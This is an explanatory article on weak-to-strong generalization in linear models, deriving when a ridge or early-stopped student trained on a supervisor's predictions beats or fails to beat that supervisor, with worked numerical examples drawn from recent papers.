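# How differences in regularization let a student outperform its supervisor in linear models

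## What does it mean for a student to outperform its supervisor in a linear model?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained only on the predictions of a less accurate model ends up more accurate than that model. The less accurate model, called the supervisor, trains on true labels and then labels new data. The other model, called the student, trains on those predictions without access to any true labels. Interest in the subject comes from AI safety, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can already study a version of that problem by having a small model label data for a large one. Much of the theory, though, concerns linear regression, where the student's error has an exact formula.

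Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained language model, the supervisor, on true labels for a task (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower job). The supervisor then labelled examples outside its training set, and the team fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on true labels and called its performance the strong ceiling. The largest student was GPT-4. The smallest supervisors were "GPT-2-level" in ability, but they were models from the GPT-4 family, not GPT-2 itself.

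To score the outcome, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a performance score such as accuracy. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's score. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0, as the research group EleutherAI pointed out when describing the same setup.

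On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for confident answers, even where they contradict the labels. In its summary, OpenAI placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, and on reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer) they usually recovered around 10%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) ran the setup on 12 pairs of smaller models and 15 of the same language tasks. It illustrates the puzzle with a student at 60% accuracy that trains on the labels of a supervisor at 70% and reaches 75%.

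As Burns and colleagues noted, a student that fits its supervisor's labels exactly on unlimited data should reproduce the supervisor, giving a PGR of zero. To outperform the supervisor, the student needs something that keeps it from fitting the labels exactly and that blocks more of the supervisor's errors than of its correct predictions. In a language model, this could be pretraining, the architecture, the optimizer or when training ends (the OpenAI students did drift towards their supervisors' errors when the gap in size was large), and the effects are hard to separate. In a linear model, one can write down each candidate and calculate its effect.

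### Two regressions in a row

A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and the weights are its coefficients. The features come from a feature map, a fixed transformation of the input. The model only has to be linear in its coefficients, so a feature may be the square of an input, or the output of one unit in a large neural network whose internal weights are fixed.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes the protocol in a form that most of the theory shares. The supervisor first fits its coefficients to a limited number of inputs, each labeled with the value of a true linear function, the target, plus random noise. The supervisor then predicts labels for fresh, unlabeled inputs from the same distribution, and the student fits its own coefficients to those predictions.

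The student's labels therefore carry no new noise. They are an exact linear function of the features, though not the true one. If the student can represent that function, has enough inputs and trains without regularization, it will recover the supervisor's coefficients exactly.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define the student's gain as the supervisor's excess error minus the student's, so the student outperforms its supervisor when the gain is positive. A model's excess error is its mean squared error against the noiseless target, averaged over the random draws of the supervisor's data, the label noise and the student's inputs. Moniri and Hassani also count the noise in a test label as part of the error, but this adds the same amount to both models' errors and leaves the gain unchanged.

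*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) defines the PGR with errors in place of accuracies, so the gain is also its numerator. The denominator depends on how well the student would do with true labels. A positive gain means only that the student beats its supervisor, and the student may still fall far short of what it would achieve with true labels.

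### Ridge penalty, training time and feature map

When training examples are few and noisy, the coefficients that fit them best also fit some of the noise. Statisticians split the resulting error into variance and bias. Variance measures how much a fitted coefficient would vary across new training sets. Bias is the distance between its average over those sets and the true value. Regularizing a regression by pulling its coefficients towards zero lowers the variance and usually adds bias, but a moderate pull often lowers the total error.

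Ridge regression does this with a penalty. It picks the coefficients that minimize the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, so a larger λ means a stronger pull towards zero. The effect is easiest to follow after a change of axes. Features usually correlate with one another, but one can always recombine them into new ones that do not. Each recombined feature is a direction, with its own variance e_k, and the regression falls apart into separate problems with one unknown number each. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, write out the expected squared error of a ridge coefficient in direction k, where b_k is the true coefficient, n the number of examples, σ² the variance of the label noise, and e_k the feature's variance in the training sample:

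b_k² · λ²/(e_k + λ)² + (σ²/n) · e_k/(e_k + λ)²

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero without a penalty and grows with λ. The second is the variance. Without a penalty it equals σ²/(n·e_k), which is large when e_k is small. A feature that barely varies provides little information about its coefficient, so noise has a large effect on the estimate. This is one reason supervisors err mostly in low-variance directions.

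Stopping training early also shrinks coefficients toward zero, much as a ridge penalty does. Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and takes many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Coefficients on high-variance features reach their final values quickly, while those on low-variance features move slowly and are still near zero if training stops early. Ali and colleagues matched the two methods by setting the training time t equal to 1/λ. They proved that, at every point of the path, the expected coefficient error of early stopping (with infinitely small steps) is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. The two methods are close but never identical, because no single λ reproduces the effect of a given training time in all directions. Theorems about one method therefore don't automatically apply to the other. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong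 Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses ridge students and leaves early stopping as an open direction.

The third factor is the feature map. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the features of both models as linear transformations of one common set of basis functions. These transformations can stretch a direction, shrink it or delete it. Stretching a direction raises the feature's variance, so the same penalty has less effect there. If the student's map lacks a direction, the student cannot use it, whatever the penalty.

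All three make some functions easier for a learner to reach than others. Together with the starting point of training, they make up the learner's inductive bias, which is its preference among functions before it receives any labels.

### What the student does to the supervisor's prediction

Now suppose the student has unlimited inputs, so its sample introduces no randomness. (With limited inputs, the shortage itself removes part of the supervisor's prediction, a complication we discuss later.) If the supervisor's coefficient in direction k is t_k and the student's is c, the average squared difference between their predictions in that direction is e_k·(c − t_k)².

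A ridge student minimizes this plus λc². Setting the derivative to zero gives e_k·(c − t_k) + λc = 0, and hence

c = t_k · e_k/(e_k + λ).

A student under gradient descent moves c at a speed proportional to the distance still to go, e_k·(t_k − c). Starting from zero and stopping at training time t (with no subscript), it arrives at

c = t_k · (1 − exp(−e_k·t)).

Medvedev and colleagues derive the same expression for a very wide network in which only the last layer trains. In both cases, the student's coefficient along each direction k is the supervisor's coefficient multiplied by a factor s_k between 0 and 1. These factors make up the student's spectral filter. If a direction is missing from the student's feature map, its s_k is 0.

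| Feature variance e_k | Ridge student, λ = 0.1 | Early-stopped student, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both filters keep most of each strong direction and nearly remove the weak ones. The early-stopped student has a sharper cutoff and keeps almost all of the first direction, while ridge shrinks it by 9%.

The shrinkage factors depend on the student's features and settings, not on the target. The student cannot detect errors, so it shrinks each coefficient by the same factor whether or not the coefficient is correct. Whether this helps depends on which coefficients contain the supervisor's errors.

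The formulas also assume that the student's coefficients start at zero. If they start at other values, such as those from pretraining, the student ends up between that starting point and the supervisor, and the formulas need an extra term.

### The overshoot condition

In direction k the supervisor contributes e_k·(t_k − b_k)² to the excess error, and the student contributes e_k·(s_k·t_k − b_k)². Subtracting the second from the first and factoring gives the gain from that direction:

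gain_k = e_k · t_k² · (1 − s_k) · (1 + s_k − 2b_k/t_k)

The first three factors are never negative. So, provided the student shrinks at all (s_k below 1) and there is something to shrink (t_k not zero), the sign rests on the last factor. Direction k contributes a gain exactly when

b_k/t_k < (1 + s_k)/2.

Shrinking helps when the supervisor's coefficient is larger than the true one, though a slight overshoot is not always enough. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with a single number, where the target is 1 and the student halves whatever it receives. A supervisor at 2 is off by 1, but its student makes no error. A supervisor at exactly 1 produces a student at 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. Under the condition, the break-even ratio of target to supervisor is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, which puts the supervisor at 4/3. The supervisor is then 1/3 too high and its student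 is 1/3 too low, so their errors are equal in size.

Any amount of shrinkage, even to zero, reduces the student's error in a direction where the true coefficient b_k is zero or has the opposite sign to the supervisor's coefficient t_k. The same is true where the two have the same sign but t_k is more than twice b_k in size. If the supervisor overshoots by less than that, the student has to shrink gently, with a shrinkage factor s_k above 2b_k/t_k − 1. Whenever the supervisor overshoots, the best factor is b_k/t_k, which makes the student's coefficient exactly right. Where the supervisor undershoots, any further shrinkage increases the error.

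The total gain is the sum over directions, and a student usually increases the error in some directions while reducing it in others. Take two features with variances 1 and 0.1, and a target that uses only the first, with coefficient 1. Suppose the supervisor has a coefficient of 1 on both, so its first coefficient is correct and its second is pure noise. Its excess error is 0.1. A ridge student with λ = 0.1 adds about 0.008 to the error by shrinking the correct coefficient and removes 0.075 by halving the spurious one. Its error is therefore 0.033, a third of the supervisor's. The early-stopped student with t = 10 has an error of 0.040. But if the ridge penalty is raised to 1, the student halves the correct coefficient, which adds 0.25 to the error, more than it removes by shrinking the spurious one. Its error is then 0.251, two and a half times the supervisor's.

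Overshoot need not come from a supervisor that is systematically too bold. A regression with no penalty and more examples than features is right on average: its coefficient is b_k plus a random error of mean zero and some variance v_k. Squaring makes the random error count, because the average of t_k² is then b_k² + v_k. Averaged over training sets, the condition becomes

b_k²/(b_k² + v_k) < (1 + s_k)/2.

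The left side is below 1 whenever there is any noise, so a sufficiently gentle filter reduces the average error in every noisy direction. An unbiased supervisor's estimate is too large in mean square, which is also how the error is measured.

Li and Cai prove an exact identity for any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, whether it uses ridge regression, gradient descent or another method. The gain equals the mean square of the supervisor's prediction, minus the mean square of the student's, minus twice the average product of the target and the difference between the two predictions (supervisor minus student). Applying the identity to one direction at a time gives the formula above. The student's penalty and stopping time must stay fixed whatever the labels are, because its predictions stop being linear in the labels if it retunes them for each new set.

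### Why linear models, and what they leave out

Linear models are relevant here because they describe two ways of training modern networks. A linear probe, which is common in practice, is a linear model on the internal activations of a frozen network, so it fits the protocol exactly. Full fine-tuning fits approximately when a large pretrained network changes only a little. Its output then changes almost linearly in its parameters, and it behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of "neural tangent" features, one for each parameter. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) uses one linear setup to represent both practices. Wu and colleagues add that earlier experiments on language models found fine-tuning close to kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite feature map.

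A linear model with a fixed feature map cannot show the effect of learning new features, and there is evidence that this effect is important. Moniri and Hassani point out that in the OpenAI experiments, students gained substantially more when fine-tuning updated their features than when it trained only a linear output layer. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a linear convolutional supervisor that cannot avoid sizeable errors on the task and a two-layer nonlinear student that learns its own features. With enough data, the student's test error comes near zero while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. But when training continued until the student matched every label, its test error rose to about the supervisor's level.

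Squared error is a further simplification. The language tasks in the original experiments were yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose a filter has the same factor in every direction, so the student is a scaled-down copy of its supervisor. If the supervisor overshoots, the copy can have a much lower squared error. But if the answer is the sign of the prediction, scaling doesn't change any answers, and the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor. The student can be more accurate only if the filter's factor varies between directions.

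## When does a student gain nothing?

In several situations, a student in a linear model cannot outperform its supervisor, and the proof for each is a few lines long. These proofs also help explain the gains, because any student that outperforms its supervisor must violate at least one assumption of each proof.

### The student copies its supervisor

As we saw, a student with enough inputs and no regularization recovers its supervisor exactly, provided its features can express the supervisor's prediction.

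A student gains nothing over its supervisor if it brings its training error down to zero on at least d linearly independent inputs, where d is its number of features. Inputs are linearly independent if no input's features are a weighted sum of the others'. Only the supervisor's function has zero training error on these inputs, so the student learns that function. Every factor s_k in the spectral filter is then 1, and the gain is zero in every direction. For a student with 500 features, 500 such inputs are enough, and adding more doesn't change the result.

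Extra capacity alone doesn't let a student outperform its supervisor. A student might have all of its supervisor's features and 10,000 others. Given enough inputs labeled by the supervisor, it sets the extra coefficients to zero and reproduces the supervisor's predictions. It might do far better with true labels, but the supervisor's labels provide no information about what the extra features could add. This holds regardless of the supervisor's accuracy or regularization penalty.

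### The supervisor is already the best its features allow

The span of a feature map is the set of all weighted sums of its features. If the supervisor has enough labeled data to find the lowest-error function in the span of its features, a student with the same features can't do better, because it can only learn functions in that span.

One can also calculate how much the student loses. Let f be the target, g the supervisor's prediction and h the student's. The supervisor's remaining error, f − g, must have an average product of zero with every function in the span. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of one of those functions to g (or subtracting it) would lower the error, and g would not be the best. The difference g − h is itself in the span, so the cross term disappears when one expands the square:

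mean of (f − h)² = mean of (f − g)² + mean of (g − h)²

The last term is the misfit, the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. The student's error is the supervisor's error plus the misfit, so any departure from the supervisor's predictions makes the student worse than the supervisor. The student's penalty, training time and number of inputs affect only which h it learns. The proof also covers a student that has only some of the supervisor's features.

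For example, let the target be 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and let both models use only x₁. The best supervisor has a coefficient of 2 and an error of 1. A student that halves this coefficient has an error of 2. The supervisor misses a fifth of the target's variance, but no student without x₂ can recover it.

Few supervisors are in this position. A supervisor trained on a limited number of noisy labels also makes errors inside its span, and a student with the same features may be able to reduce those errors.

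### The supervisor makes the best use of its data

Sometimes a student can't reduce the errors inside the span either. In Moniri and Hassani's setting, the inputs are normally distributed and isotropic, meaning that the d input dimensions are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Each of the target's coefficients is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the target's norm is close to 1. This distribution is the prior, which describes what is known about the target before any data arrive. The supervisor gets n labels with noise variance σ², and its aspect ratio γ_t is d/n.

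Bayes' rule combines the prior and the data into a posterior, the distribution of the target given the labels. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density at a coefficient vector β is

−(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) − d·‖β‖²/2

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Multiplying by −2σ²/n turns this into the average squared error plus σ²(d/n)·‖β‖². That is the ridge objective with λ_t = σ²γ_t. The ridge solution is therefore the peak of the posterior and, because the posterior is normal, also its mean.

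The posterior mean is hard to beat for a reason similar to the one in the previous case. Given the data, the difference between the target and the posterior mean averages to zero. The student's coefficients depend only on the supervisor's predictions and on fresh inputs, which provide no further information about the target. The cross term averages to zero again, and

average student error = average supervisor error + average misfit.

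This holds for a student with any penalty, features or training method, linear or not, unless the student has outside information about the target, for instance from pretraining on related tasks.

Suppose σ² = 1 and γ_t = 0.5, so that there are two training examples per dimension, and the target has norm 1. The best penalty is then λ_t = 0.5, and Moniri and Hassani's formula gives the supervisor an excess error of √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Always predicting zero would have an error of 1. Treating that zero predictor as a student shows that the supervisor's mean squared prediction is 1 − 0.414 = 0.586. Now take a student with plentiful inputs and λ_s = 1, which halves every coefficient. Its misfit is a quarter of 0.586, or 0.146, and its error is 0.561. For a student that multiplies every coefficient by s, the error is

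0.414 + 0.586·(1 − s)².

Shrinking by 10% raises the error by only 0.006, and so does enlarging by 10%. No value of s lowers it.

The overshoot condition leads to the same result. For the posterior mean, the average of t_k·b_k equals the average of t_k², so the averaged ratio of target to supervisor is exactly 1. A student that shrinks gains only if this ratio is below (1 + s_k)/2, which is less than 1, so it cannot gain. A supervisor with a smaller penalty than the posterior mean's still overshoots, and a ridge student gains nothing from one with a larger penalty, as Moniri and Hassani prove.

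The result holds on average over targets. If the true coefficients all happened to be close to zero, a student that shrank its supervisor's predictions would do better. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proved a version for a fixed target of known norm, again with isotropic normal inputs. As the number of dimensions grows along with the number of examples, no method that treats all directions alike (one whose estimated coefficients rotate along with the inputs) can have a lower error than ridge regression with the right penalty. A ridge student with fresh isotropic inputs also treats all directions alike, so this bound applies to it even when the target is fixed. Dicker's formula gives the same 0.414 for the numbers above.

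The argument doesn't depend on isotropic inputs, though they make the error easy to calculate. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) shows that the best penalty has the same formula whatever the correlations between inputs, as long as the target's coefficients are random and uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances.

The prior matters much more. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) shows that using no penalty can be optimal, even with noisy labels, when the target's coefficients are larger in the high-variance directions of the data. Ridge regression with λ_t = σ²γ_t is not the posterior mean for such targets, so the proof does not apply.

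### When misfit is a gain

In the last two cases, the student loses exactly as much as its misfit. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which the misfit counts in the student's favor:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

They assume that the student chooses from a convex class of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The class must contain the target, but the supervisor's function can be anything. The student must find the function in the class that is closest to the supervisor's over the whole input distribution.

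The proof is geometric. The target, the supervisor and the student are three points, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between the two functions. Because the class is convex, it contains the line segment from the student to the target. If the angle at the student between the supervisor and the target were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the target would bring the student closer to the supervisor. That is impossible, because the student is already the closest point in the class to the supervisor. So the angle is at least 90 degrees, and the squared distance from the supervisor to the target is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

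If the student's class contains the supervisor's function, the closest function in the class is the supervisor's own, so the student again copies the supervisor and the misfit is zero. Under these assumptions, the student gains if and only if the misfit is nonzero.

For linear models with no penalty and plentiful inputs, Li and Cai show that the student's gain equals the mean square of the supervisor's error outside the student's span, minus the mean square of the part of the target outside that span. If the target lies inside the span, the gain equals the misfit, so Charikar and colleagues' inequality becomes an equality. If the second term is larger than the first, the student does worse than its supervisor. For example, a student that lacks a feature its supervisor uses well will have a large misfit and a higher error than the supervisor.

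The misfit alone therefore can't show whether the student gains or loses. When the supervisor is the best function in the shared span, the right angle in the triangle is at the supervisor, and the student's error is the supervisor's error plus the misfit. Under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions, the right angle is at the student, and the student's error is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. To demonstrate this in a simulation, they pretrained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on artificial regression tasks, froze both, and fitted linear models to their outputs on 100 new tasks. The student gained by almost exactly the misfit when it used the eight-layer network, and lost by almost exactly the misfit when they swapped the networks. When they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, the eight-layer student lost too. They attribute this to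 the simpler network learning the better representation from so little data.

The theorem can also apply to a student with a ridge penalty, even though such a student doesn't choose the function closest to its supervisor's overall. It chooses the closest among all functions whose squared coefficients add up to no more than its own, because a closer one in that set would have had a lower penalized error. The set is convex, so the student gains at least its misfit if the target's squared coefficients add up to no more than the student's.

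In the earlier example with two features, of variance 1 and 0.1, the student can do better or worse than its supervisor, depending on λ. The target's coefficients are 1 and 0, and the supervisor's are 1 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the student's coefficients are 0.91 and 0.50. Their squares sum to 1.08, compared with 1 for the target. The misfit is 0.033, and the student's error is 0.067 lower than the supervisor's. With λ = 1, the squares of the student's coefficients sum to only 0.26, and the guarantee no longer applies. The misfit is ten times larger, at 0.333, but the student's error is 0.151 higher than the supervisor's.

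Real data rarely meet the assumptions exactly. Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem for a target slightly outside the class and a student with finitely many inputs. It adds error terms to the bound, and if these exceed the misfit, the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain. They also tested eight supervisors of different sizes on Lipop, a dataset for predicting a property of molecules. The best student's error was 1.071, above the original bound of 0.897, and the other seven students also exceeded their bounds. The bound was still useful for ranking, because the student with the lowest bound also had the lowest error.

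### Averaging over possible supervisors

If the student's class is not convex, the student can do worse than its supervisor even when the class contains the target. Suppose there is one feature with variance 1, the true coefficient is 3, and the student's coefficient can only be 0 or 3. If the supervisor's coefficient is 1, training gives the student 0, because 0 is closer to 1 than 3 is. The student's error is then 9, compared with 4 for the supervisor.

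Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the assumption of convexity and also the assumption that the class contains the target. Their result concerns errors averaged over the random training of both models. For squared error, their proof contains an exact identity:

student's error = supervisor's error − misfit + 2 · average of (f − h)(ḡ − h)

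Here f is the target and h is the student's prediction, as before. The new quantity ḡ is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this particular student. If h equals ḡ, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit, whatever the target is. (Bregman divergences are a family of error measures that includes squared error. Xu and colleagues prove similar bounds for the whole family and apply them to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.)

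They call ḡ the "posterior mean teacher", which is easy to confuse with the posterior mean in the ridge argument. ḡ is an average over possible supervisors, given the student, while the posterior mean in the ridge argument is an average over possible targets, given the supervisor's data.

Suppose the student lacks a feature with variance 0.1, and label noise gives half of all supervisors a coefficient of +1 on that feature and the other half −1. Both kinds of supervisor lead to the same student. The supervisors' average coefficient is 0, the same as the student's, so the condition holds. If the true coefficient is 5, the supervisors' average error from this feature is 2.6 and the student's is 2.5. The gain is 0.1, equal to the misfit, even though the target lies well outside the student's class.

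The condition guarantees a gain if the misfit isn't zero, but a student can also gain without meeting it. When a ridge student has plentiful inputs, dividing each of its coefficients by the factor s_k recovers the supervisor. Only one supervisor could therefore have produced that student, so ḡ is the supervisor's own prediction, and the condition holds only if the student is a copy of the supervisor. Any gain the ridge student makes beyond its misfit, such as the one in the two-feature example, comes from the last term of the identity.

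Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide ridge student meets the condition in the limit when it has fewer inputs than the supervisor has dimensions. If the supervisor's coefficients each have variance B and the number of inputs is a fraction q of the number of dimensions, the gain approaches B(1 − q). It vanishes as q approaches 1, where the student copies the supervisor. This example favors the student because the inputs and coefficients scale so that the average supervisor's predictions shrink to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The supervisor's predictions are then almost entirely random variation, so the student loses no signal by discarding part of them.

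### Same penalty, same features and same inductive bias

The proofs that a student gains nothing in these cases require surprisingly little to be the same between the student and its supervisor. The two models can have the same penalty value, feature map or overall inductive bias, so calling them "the same" is too vague to summarize when a student gains nothing.

| Proof | Penalty | Features | Other conditions |
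|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Zero for the student, any for the supervisor | The student's can express the supervisor's prediction | Enough inputs, training to convergence |
| Best in the span | Any for the student | The student's span lies within the supervisor's | The supervisor has the lowest error in its span |
| Posterior mean | σ²γ_t for the supervisor (with the prior above), any for the student | Any for the student | The student has no further information about the target |

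A student can gain even when its penalty equals its supervisor's, and none of the proofs requires the penalties to be equal. If both models have λ = 0.1, the student shrinks coefficients that the supervisor has already shrunk, and this second round can help. The same penalty can also have different effects on different feature maps. With λ = 0.1, a student halves its supervisor's coefficient on a feature with variance 0.1. If the student's map doubles that feature, its variance becomes 0.4, and the student keeps 80% of the supervisor's prediction in that direction.

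Only the best-in-the-span proof depends on how the two feature maps compare, and it doesn't require them to be identical. For example, doubling one of the student's features changes its map but not its span. The student still can't outperform the supervisor, even though it now shrinks that feature less and so has a different inductive bias.

None of the proofs requires the two models to have the same inductive bias. Even a student with the same features, penalty, starting point and training time as its supervisor learns from different data. Zeinalpour and Najafi give both models the same features and no penalty, and train both to convergence. The student still outperforms its supervisor for some numbers of inputs below the number of features. It loses too much of the signal if there are too few inputs, and inherits the supervisor's noise if there are too many.

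## How can a different ridge penalty produce a gain?

A supervisor whose ridge penalty is too small fits some of the noise in its labels, so its coefficients are too large in mean square. A student with its own penalty shrinks them again, which can bring them closer to the target. Moniri and Hassani calculated the student's gain or loss for every combination of the two penalties and the two sample sizes.

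The setting is the one from the posterior-mean proof, with isotropic inputs and a target whose norm is close to 1. The student fits the supervisor's predictions on n_s fresh inputs with penalty λ_s. A tuned supervisor uses the best penalty, λ_t = σ²γ_t. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) note in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* that the best penalty for a target with norm r is σ²γ_t/r², so a weaker signal needs more shrinkage.

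### The error formulas

Moniri and Hassani let the number of dimensions d and the sample sizes n_t and n_s grow together, keeping the aspect ratios γ_t = d/n_t and γ_s = d/n_s fixed. Noise continues to matter in this proportional limit because the number of examples per coefficient stays the same, whereas with a fixed number of dimensions, unlimited data would average the noise away. The errors of both models still converge to fixed values that don't depend on the particular sample.

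Although every direction has a true variance of 1, its variance e_k within a finite sample is different. With two examples per dimension, the sample variances spread from about 0.09 to 2.9. Their distribution in the limit is the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, and the error formulas need two averages over it:

m₁ = average of 1/(e_k + λ)

m₂ = average of 1/(e_k + λ)²

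The first has a closed form,

m₁ = [√((1 + γ + λ)² − 4γ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ)

and the second is minus its derivative with respect to λ. Write m_t1 and m_t2 for the values at the supervisor's penalty and aspect ratio, and m_s1 and m_s2 for those at the student's. The supervisor's excess error is then

λ_t²·m_t2 + σ²γ_t·(m_t1 − λ_t·m_t2)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. This is the formula of Ali and colleagues for a single direction, added up over all directions. Statisticians already knew this part. The new result is the student's error minus the supervisor's:

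(σ²γ_t − λ_t)·(m_t1 − λ_t·m_t2)·(λ_s²·m_s2 − 2λ_s·m_s1) + λ_s²·m_s2·(1 − λ_t·m_t1)

A negative value means the student gains. The second term is the harm done by shrinking what the supervisor got right. It equals the average squared fraction that the student removes, times a measure of how much of the target the supervisor has learned, so it is never negative. Any gain must therefore come from the first term. Its middle factor is always positive and its last factor is negative for any positive λ_s, so the term is negative only if λ_t is below σ²γ_t, which means the student can gain only if its supervisor is under-regularized.

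The proof relies on the two samples being independent. In high dimensions, the directions in which the student's inputs vary little are unrelated to those in which the supervisor's inputs vary little. Averages that involve both samples therefore split into products of averages, one for each model. In the NeurIPS version, Moniri and Hassani add that the inputs don't have to be normally distributed, because only their means and covariances affect the limit.

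### A worked example

With σ² = 1 and γ_t = 0.5 again, the tuned penalty is 0.5. If the student has unlimited inputs, every direction has variance 1 in its data, and the student multiplies all its supervisor's coefficients by the same factor, s = 1/(1 + λ_s).

A supervisor with λ_t = 0.1 is under-regularized. According to the formulas, its squared coefficients add up to 1.307 on average, compared with 1 for the target. Multiplying each of its coefficients by the true one and adding up the products gives 0.852. Its error is therefore 1 − 2·0.852 + 1.307, or 0.604 before rounding. The student's error is

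1 − 1.703·s + 1.307·s²

With the same penalty as its supervisor, the student has s = 0.91 and an error of 0.532. The best factor is 0.65, which corresponds to λ_s of about 0.53 and gives an error of 0.445. Above λ_s of about 2.3, the student removes so much of the target that it does worse than its supervisor. The same calculation for other supervisors gives:

| λ_t | Supervisor's error | Student with λ_s = λ_t | Best student | Student gains for |
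|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 (λ_s = 1) | any λ_s above 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.532 | 0.445 (λ_s = 0.53) | λ_s below 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.437 | 0.423 | 0.418 (λ_s = 0.18) | λ_s below 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.479 | 0.414 (a copy) | no λ_s |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.645 | 0.455 (a copy) | no λ_s |

The best students come close to the tuned supervisor's 0.414 but never reach it. A ridge supervisor shrinks most in the directions where its sample has little variance, which is also where its estimates are noisiest. The student's plentiful inputs vary equally in all directions and contain no information about which of the supervisor's coefficients are unreliable, so the student has to shrink all the coefficients by the same factor.

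This limitation matters more as the supervisor gets noisier. With γ_t = 0.9, an unpenalized supervisor has an error of 9. Its best student reduces this to 0.90, a large gain but barely better than always predicting zero. A tuned supervisor with the same data would have an error of 0.59. As γ_t approaches 1, the unpenalized supervisor's error grows without bound, and a fixed penalty can only divide that error by a fixed number. Moniri and Hassani plotted the student's error against γ_t for nearly unpenalized supervisors and students with ten inputs per dimension, and it also peaked at γ_t = 1. With tuned supervisors, the peak disappeared.

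With a small enough penalty, a student with more inputs than dimensions outperforms any supervisor that is even slightly under-regularized, as the last column of the table illustrates. This is because, when λ_s is small, the benefit in the formula is proportional to λ_s and the harm to λ_s². Moniri and Hassani's theorem gives an upper limit on λ_s below which the student always gains.

The formulas were compared with simulations in 500 dimensions, averaged over ten trials for each pair of penalties. In one set, σ was 1 and both models had 2,000 inputs, so the tuned λ_t was 0.25. The simulated differences in error closely followed the predicted ones. With these settings, the formula gives an error of 0.260 for a supervisor with λ_t = 0.1 and 0.244 for a student with the same penalty. The student stops outperforming this supervisor when λ_s reaches about 0.26.

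### Why an over-regularized supervisor wins

If λ_t is at least σ²γ_t, neither term in the formula for the difference is negative, so the student cannot outperform its supervisor, whatever the student's penalty and sample size.

The student does not improve on the supervisor here because the supervisor's coefficients are already too small, and a ridge penalty can only make them smaller. In the worked example, a supervisor with λ_t = 1 has an error of 0.455. Enlarging all of its coefficients by 32% would lower the error to 0.421, but the student's penalty cannot enlarge them. Even a mild penalty of λ_s = 0.1 raises the error to 0.477.

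The result therefore applies to students that train only on the supervisor's predictions and whose own predictions are used without being combined with the supervisor's. Dang and colleagues can improve on an over-regularized supervisor by scaling up its prediction and subtracting part of the student's, but they need some true labels to choose how much to scale and subtract.

A ridge student can improve on a supervisor whose penalty is too small, but it can only do worse than one whose penalty is too large, even if the two supervisors have the same error. For example, with σ² = 1 and γ_t = 0.5, supervisors with λ_t = 0.3 and λ_t ≈ 0.83 both have an error of 0.437.

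### Students with fewer inputs than dimensions

A student with fewer inputs than dimensions has no data in some directions, and ridge regression sets its coefficients there to zero. With 416 inputs in 500 dimensions, this affects 84 directions, or 16.8% of the total. The student loses whatever the supervisor learned in those directions, even if the student's penalty is close to zero.

The formula gives a simple expression for this loss. As λ_s goes to zero, the student's error becomes

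supervisor's error + (1 − 1/γ_s)·(1 − supervisor's error)

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The unpenalized student's error lies a fraction 1 − 1/γ_s of the way from its supervisor's error to 1. This fraction is the share of directions without data. The student therefore has a lower error than its supervisor only if the supervisor does worse than always predicting zero.

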